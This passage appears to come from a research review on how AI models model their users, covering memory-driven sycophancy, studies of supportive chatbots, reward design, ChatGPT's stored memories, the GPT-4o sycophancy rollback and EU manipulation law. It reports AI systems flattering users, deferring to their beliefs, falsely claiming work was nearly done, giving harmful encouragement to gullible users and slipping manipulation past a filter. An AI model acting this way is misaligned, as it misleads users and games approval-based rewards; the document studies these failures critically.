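| Model | Deferred to the user's beliefs | Brought up irrelevant memories | Missed useful memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 4% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.5% | 18% | 2% |
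| GPT-4o | 88% | 13% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 59.5% | 4% |

An assistant that ignored its memories would do well in the first two columns and badly in the third. Pulipaka and colleagues got this result when they supplied only memories worded similarly enough to the question. With a strict similarity threshold, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. Having another language model choose the memories reduced intrusions from 50% to 31% but barely affected sycophancy.

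The most promising remedy was to instruct models to judge whether each memory was relevant and never to treat the user's opinions as facts. The researchers refined this instruction automatically using examples of failures. It changes how a model uses a memory without removing it, which makes sense because the same entry can be useful for one question and misleading for another. The programmer's dislike of automated tests is a good reason to explain them patiently, but it has no bearing on whether the refund code needs them. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) likewise tests whether an assistant can tell when to use a memory, limit its influence, update it or ignore it.

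### What agreement does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how agreement affects the person who receives it. In two experiments, participants imagined being in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticised them. Participants in a third experiment discussed a real conflict of their own with a supportive or critical chatbot over eight exchanges. The table shows how ratings on a seven-point scale differed between participants who were supported and those who were criticised.

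| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, human or AI named as the source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the imagined conflict. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of letters after criticism and 50% after support.

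The tone of the reply did not significantly affect how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. This supports treating tone and agreement separately, so making a sycophantic assistant sound less friendly would probably not help. Participants who thought the reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who thought it came from a person, but the reply influenced both groups' judgement about equally.

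People nevertheless preferred the supportive replies, rating their quality about 9% to 15% higher, and were more likely to want to use the same source again. Cheng and colleagues suggest that such replies let people keep a good opinion of themselves without changing anything. Participants often described the supportive chatbot as fair or objective, and in one experiment agreement had a stronger effect on those who saw the source as objective. Supportive replies also mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may have made an apology seem less necessary.

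The comparison leaves out the kind of reply a good adviser might give. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that the critical chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The difference between the groups therefore combines the effect of support with the effect of condemnation. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. The imagined conflicts are therefore better evidence of distorted judgement, although the live chats better show that the effect extends to people's own lives.

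The researchers had told the chatbots which side to take, so the chatbots did not need a user model to have these effects. But the finding shows why approval is a poor training target. If users rate support more highly even when it makes them less willing to apologise, a model trained on their ratings will learn to provide it. The next section covers a real case of excessive agreement, the withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025.

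### Predicting the user in order to do the task

Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, trained an assistant to predict its user for a different purpose, to improve drafts before showing them. The assistant, based on the small model Qwen3-8B, can ask a question, write a draft or submit its last draft as final. When it writes a draft, it first predicts the user's reply. If the predicted reply sounds dissatisfied, it revises the draft, up to three times.

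Suppose the programmer asks for a function that calculates refunds. The assistant writes one, predicts that she would reply "You forgot store credit", and adds store credit before showing her the code.

Training had two parts. The assistant learned to predict replies by comparing its predictions with what a simulated user said about each draft, including drafts that the assistant had discarded. It also received a reward based on the whole conversation:

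reward = task success − 0.01 × user effort

Task success meant a correct answer in maths, the share of automated tests passed in coding, and similarity to a reference document in writing. The effort score, from 0 to 1, combined the number of turns with the length of the visible messages. Training gave no separate reward for accurate predictions.

| Version | Maths | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
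| Untrained model | 69.1 | 34.0 | 13.7 |
| Trained with the same reward, without drafting and predicting | 74.1 | 48.9 | 17.9 |
| Drafts and predicts, but not trained to predict well | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 |
| Full system | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 |

The last two rows show the effect of better predictions alone. The gains of 1.8, 4.1 and 1.1 points are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, but the researchers again found gains in all three subjects when they repeated the comparison without the penalty for effort. Prediction training also reduced the number of replies users had to write by 8% in coding and 17% in writing, with little change in maths. These results are more encouraging than those of Gong and colleagues, who found that theory-of-mind training and prompts did not reliably make answers more accurate.

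No people took part, and Zeng and colleagues call a study with human users the most important next step. The simulated user was a larger model from the same family as the assistant, which may have made its replies easier to predict than a person's. The simulated user also had reference information about the task, which a real user may lack. For example, a programmer who has forgotten about store credit won't complain that it is missing, so accurately predicting her reply would not reveal the error.

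The penalty for user effort also lowered the system's scores, which were 82.2 in maths and 54.4 in coding without it. Developers who gave the penalty more weight could end up with an assistant that asks the programmer fewer questions but gets her refund rules wrong.

### The reward, the timing and the judge

The assistant built by Zeng and colleagues revises its drafts until it expects the user to be satisfied. This could easily lead it to choose the most flattering answer, but its reward depends on whether the code passes its tests, so it gains nothing by pleasing the user with broken code. The experiment by Williams and colleagues instead used the user's satisfaction as the reward.

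The timing of a rating matters when the person giving it will learn more later. A false booking confirmation earns a good rating only because the user rates the assistant before looking for the ticket. If she rated it at the airport, the lie would not earn a good rating. The automated tests needed no delay because they could check the code immediately.

Having people judge a system's behaviour later helps less if the system can change them in the meantime. In the formal example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, planning further ahead gave the system a reason to convert him. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two, but the training was too unstable to settle whether planning further ahead increases harm.

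The choice of judge also affects how useful a user model is for manipulation. A system usually has no information about the paid rater who will score a reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share. It has much more information about a user who rates her own conversation, especially if it has a memory of her. An independent judge is harder to target individually but can still miss manipulation, as the filter did when the model began talking users out of their trips.

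The two training experiments also differed in their models, tasks and simulated users, so comparing them can't show how much each factor matters. Researchers could train two versions of Zeng and colleagues' system that differ only in their reward, one for passing tests and the other for user ratings, and include some simulated users who never check the code. If only the version rewarded for ratings learned to give those users broken code with a confident explanation, the reward would be responsible.

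Personal advice can't be checked the way tests check code. One substitute would be to ask users some weeks after a conversation whether they still thought the advice was good and, if it concerned a conflict, to ask the other person whether anything had improved. This would be slower and more expensive than collecting thumbs-up ratings, but it would give credit to advice that led to an apology the user had not wanted to make.

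## Observations of systems in use

Most of the experiments so far lasted minutes or hours, and researchers chose the task. People who use an AI system for their own purposes may do so for months without ever opening its settings page or finding out that it misjudged them. Studies of everyday use can reveal problems that nobody thought to build into an experiment. Causes are harder to identify in these studies, because the system, its users and their work can all change at once, and there is often no comparison group.

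### A teaching assistant over a semester

*Towards Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Interaction* (Wang, Saha and colleagues, 2021) followed a virtual teaching assistant called Jill Watson through ten weeks of a 376-student online master's course at Georgia Tech. Students posted questions about deadlines and course rules in a forum thread, and Jill Watson chose a pre-programmed reply drawn from the syllabus. It was far simpler than a current assistant and could not learn from the students. The students knew only that it was a virtual agent that answered questions about the class.

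Six times during the semester, students rated how humanlike, intelligent and likeable Jill Watson seemed. Ratings fell once students had seen it at work. Over the next five surveys, humanlikeness and intelligence ratings changed significantly, but likeability ratings did not. The changes were small, and for both humanlikeness and intelligence, only one of the ten pairs of surveys differed significantly, by about a third of a standard deviation. The paper's text and table give different pairs. The number of usable responses also fell from 201 to 165, so part of the change may reflect which students kept responding.

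None of these ratings measures how accurately students understood Jill Watson. A student who came to see Jill Watson as less intelligent may have learned which questions it could handle, or may have had poor interactions with it that week.

The researchers also wanted to know whether an agent could tell from how students wrote what they thought of it, which would give it a second-order model. They matched each of 551 sets of posts with the same student's next survey.

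| Feature | Link with students' ratings |
|---|---|
| Longer posts and longer sentences | Lower on all three measures |
| Higher score on a readability index | Higher on all three |
| More positive emotion | Higher for intelligence and likeability |
| More varied posts | Higher for humanlikeness |
| Closer match in meaning between question and reply | Higher on all three |

Wang and colleagues report that these features, together with the week and each student's usual post length, explained 85% to 95% of the variation in ratings. That would be extraordinary for short questions about coursework. They list no intercept in their results, the constant that normally lets a regression match the average rating. If the regressions had none, the percentages are high mostly because ratings are positive numbers. For example, if ratings average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, guessing 3 for everyone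 would "explain" 9/(9 + 1) = 90% of the variation by this method. They also didn't test their predictions on students left out of the regressions.

The readability result is doubtful too. The researchers conclude that students who wrote more readable questions thought better of Jill Watson. But their readability index estimates the school grade a reader needs, so a higher score means harder text. Unless they reversed the scale, the result implies that students who wrote less readable questions thought better of Jill Watson.

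Some of the correlations probably come from the quality of Jill Watson's replies. One student asked what percentage of the class would get an A and received a link to a mid-course survey. Such replies match the question poorly and will also lower the student's opinion of the agent. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that long questions went with low ratings because Jill Watson may have failed to answer them well. Its developers could look for bad replies directly, without inferring students' opinions.

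### When an AI system misreads a person

In *Navigating AI Fallibility* by Wang, Anyi and colleagues (2024), some students accepted false descriptions of their own personalities. The researchers wrote each description by reversing the student's answers to a personality questionnaire. Of the ten interviewed students who received one, only two rated it "not accurate at all". One student rated hers as very inaccurate but still worried that it was how other people saw her, and she sighed with relief when she learned that researchers had made it up.

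Students explained the errors with three ideas of how the AI worked, and sometimes switched between them within seconds. When they saw it as a machine, they tended to blame the input, such as a self-introduction that had left something out. When they thought it worked like a person, they forgave its errors because it had tried. When they saw it as magic, they supposed it had found a pattern they couldn't see. An expert in technology gave this last explanation for errors about himself, and added that he would have thought a person who said the same things was wrong.

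In the larger survey, 141 students received a wrong description and 57 an accurate one. The change in trust was 1.14 points less favourable among those given a wrong description, so people as a group did notice the errors. Students who knew more about AI reacted more strongly. Each extra point on a 25-point measure of AI literacy went with a further drop in trust of 0.06 points, or about 0.6 points between a score of 10 and a score of 20. Wang and colleagues point out that users who keep trusting a mistaken system may not complain, and developers could take their silence as a sign that it works. The study covered a single encounter, however, and someone who lets the first mistake pass might object after the fifth.

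These students saw claims about themselves without evidence, whereas participants in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026) could review examples from their own communications beside the traits an AI had inferred. Some changed their minds about themselves, including one who decided they had been "a little harsh" on themselves. Another saw examples of their routine compliments and settled on a rating of 2 to 3 out of 5, where the AI had given 4. A third agreed that they used charm but rejected the word "flirting". Participants also cared about how the profile would present them, whether or not it was accurate.

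People may correct an assistant's model of them for reasons other than accuracy. If a programmer working on refund code sets her expertise to "high", she may be right about her skill, want shorter answers, or dislike seeing "beginner" beside her name. The assistant could reasonably change its tone in all three cases, but it should drop its warnings about the code only in the first.

Continued use is poor evidence that a system understands its users. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an interview study, found that even serious errors did little to change how people used AI if they felt it let them do more. Rhonda, a small-business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. People like Rhonda treated AI as unreliable but still worth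 using. That judgement can be sensible and may rest on an accurate model of the system, but a developer who tracks only whether people come back will miss failures as bad as this one.

### What ChatGPT stored about 80 people

Users can correct only what they know about. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT had saved about its users. Eighty people used their right under European data-protection law to request a copy of their data, then gave their ChatGPT histories to the researchers, who found 2,050 saved memories belonging to 65 of them, or about 32 each.

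Users had asked ChatGPT to save only 4% of the memories it stored. The researchers detected requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed some phrased differently, but probably too few to change the overall finding.

| Type of content | Share of memories | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data as the law defines it | 28% | 91% |
| Specially protected data, such as health | 7% | 54% |
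| Psychological information, such as goals, beliefs or fears | 52% | Not given |

One psychological memory recorded that a user feared failure, particularly in major career decisions. OpenAI's stated policy is that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asks. GPT-4o assigned most of the labels and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on the legal categories, so the figures in the first two rows are approximate. The participants were regular users with at least 100 conversations each, and people who use ChatGPT less presumably have fewer saved memories.

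Dash and colleagues judged that 84% of the memories came directly from what the user had said. This is reassuring evidence that most were not invented, but even a memory that accurately reflects a conversation can be misleading about the person. For example, someone who asks about divorce law for a novel has not disclosed anything about her marriage. If the remaining 16% were spread evenly, each person with memories would have about five that went beyond what they had said.

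Participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) had varied and often mistaken ideas about what a chatbot remembers. A substantial group thought that memory lasted only for one conversation. Others thought of it as part of the model's training data or as active processing of information, and many said they did not understand it. The first belief matters because some people start a new chat to clear up a misunderstanding, which may still be there if the memory is persistent. A programmer who starts a new chat because the assistant took her for a beginner could meet the same assumption again, with less reason to suspect it.

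That research identified kinds of belief but cannot show how common each one is. Dash and colleagues did not ask their participants what they thought ChatGPT had saved. Researchers could measure the accuracy of users' second-order models directly by asking each volunteer to list what they think the assistant remembers about them, then comparing the list with the data the company provides.

### Plans that outlast their meaning

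Stored facts about a project can go out of date as easily as stored facts about a person. Lindley and colleagues at Microsoft Research describe this in three groups whose members worked with AI agents to different extents.

| Group | People and period (2026) | Where understanding broke down |
|---|---|---|
| A scientific team | Four participants, March to June | Discussions that settled a question never reached the agents |
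| A machine-learning research team | Seven participants, February to June | Members' readings of a shared goal drifted apart between meetings |
| The researchers' own shared workspace | The researchers themselves, March to October | Written goals stayed in use after intentions had changed |

The scientific team kept its notes, definitions and specifications in a repository that both people and agents could read. Before an analysis, an agent would ask the team structured questions one at a time. One question drew three different answers from three people who had not realised they disagreed. Team members resolved such differences by talking together at the screen, but much of that discussion never entered the repository. When one specialist handed work to another, the files usually showed what an agent had produced but often left out why.

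Members of the machine-learning team sometimes believed they were pursuing the same objective when they had slightly different ideas of what would count as success, and they often found out only at the next meeting. Meetings have always exposed such differences, but team members said that agents made the problem worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow.

In the researchers' own workspace, agents consulted the written goals and specifications first, but the team's thinking had often changed in later meetings. The workspace held transcripts of 186 meetings, though nobody could easily tell which parts an agent was using.

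Lindley and colleagues summarise the pattern as a cycle of *build, act, drift and rebuild*. Suppose the programmer and the shop's accountants agree that refunds go back to the customer's card, and she writes this in a goal file (build). The assistant writes code that follows the file (act). A month later the accountants decide to allow store credit, but nobody edits the file (drift). Someone then has to notice the change and update the file before the assistant works on the refund code again (rebuild). Until then, the assistant's model of the shop is out of date, even though it matches the file.

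Checking every record before every action would take too much time. The researchers suggest concentrating on what they call *consequential moments*, when an action depends on a record that may be out of date and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to other people's work. The programmer's assistant might ask whether the refund rule still holds before it releases new code to customers, but not before it renames a variable.

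The researchers describe their cases as illustrative and have not tested the framework. They studied few people, including a group of their own, and used AI tools to help analyse the data. They also didn't study a similar team without agents, so they can't separate drift that agents caused from drift that would have happened anyway.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of excessive agreement in a widely used assistant is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI released the update over April 24 and 25, 2025. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and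 began restoring the previous version on April 28, which took about a day.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which rate replies for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. The company knew what it had changed and what its tests had found, but its explanation of the cause was less certain.

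| What OpenAI reported as fact | What OpenAI suspected |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | The ratings favoured agreeable replies and amplified the problem |
| Several changes had each looked beneficial when tested alone | Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check |
| The update changed how the model used memory | Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect |

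OpenAI's earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The later account adds the other changes and is more cautious. OpenAI did not report training versions with one change removed at a time, the obvious way to measure how much each contributed. The training experiments with simulated users make the ratings a plausible cause, but they can't establish what happened in this model.

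OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop the sycophantic update. The update did well on standard tests, but none of the tests that OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI also compared the reactions of a small group of users who had the update with those of other users. The group with the update liked it, and OpenAI gave this more weight than the testers' doubts.

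That comparison was an experiment with many users doing their own tasks, but its weakness was that it relied on thumbs-up ratings, as the training had. If a model has learned to win approval by agreeing with people, this will appear as an improvement on a test that measures approval. Averages could also hide serious harm to a small group, such as people who were already angry or distressed.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would treat behavioural problems as grounds for stopping a launch, even when quantitative results looked good. It also planned to let some users try new versions early, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and offer a choice of personalities. Giving users more control helps those who dislike flattery but does little for those who prefer it, and the controlled studies of sycophancy suggest that many people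 do.

OpenAI's GPT-4o update is good evidence that a company can release a sycophantic model by accident and fail to notice in testing. It is weaker evidence about how AI systems model their users, because nothing in OpenAI's accounts indicates that GPT-4o singled out susceptible people.

### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative and exploitative uses of AI since February 2, 2025, about three months before the GPT-4o update. It applies to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems. Two of its bans are relevant to assistants that model their users, and each applies only when all the conditions in its column are met.

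| Condition | Ban on manipulation | Ban on exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Influence | It materially distorts behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have | It materially distorts the behaviour of a person in that group |
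| Harm | It causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | It causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to |

The distortion can be the system's aim or its effect, so a company cannot defend itself just by saying it never meant to distort anyone's behaviour. Manipulative techniques must still be "purposefully" manipulative, and the article does not specify how this applies to a habit that a model picked up in training. According to the Act's preamble, people may be aware of a technique and still be unable to resist it, which partly answers the objection that a guilt trip can be manipulative without being hidden. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

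A user model can contain traits that the list of vulnerabilities leaves out. In the training experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model learned to give harmful encouragement to users whose descriptions made them seem gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The list covers neither trait unless it results from a listed vulnerability, such as age or a disability. A case about such users might therefore have to rely on the ban on manipulation. Ordinary flattery would usually fall outside both bans because it rarely causes significant harm.

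The hardest condition to prove may be that people made a decision they would not otherwise have made. Chat logs alone can't establish this, because they don't show what the same person would have done with a different assistant. A company that randomly assigns users to two versions of a model can test it, but only if it records what they went on to decide. OpenAI's comparison before the GPT-4o release recorded ratings, preferences and patterns of use.
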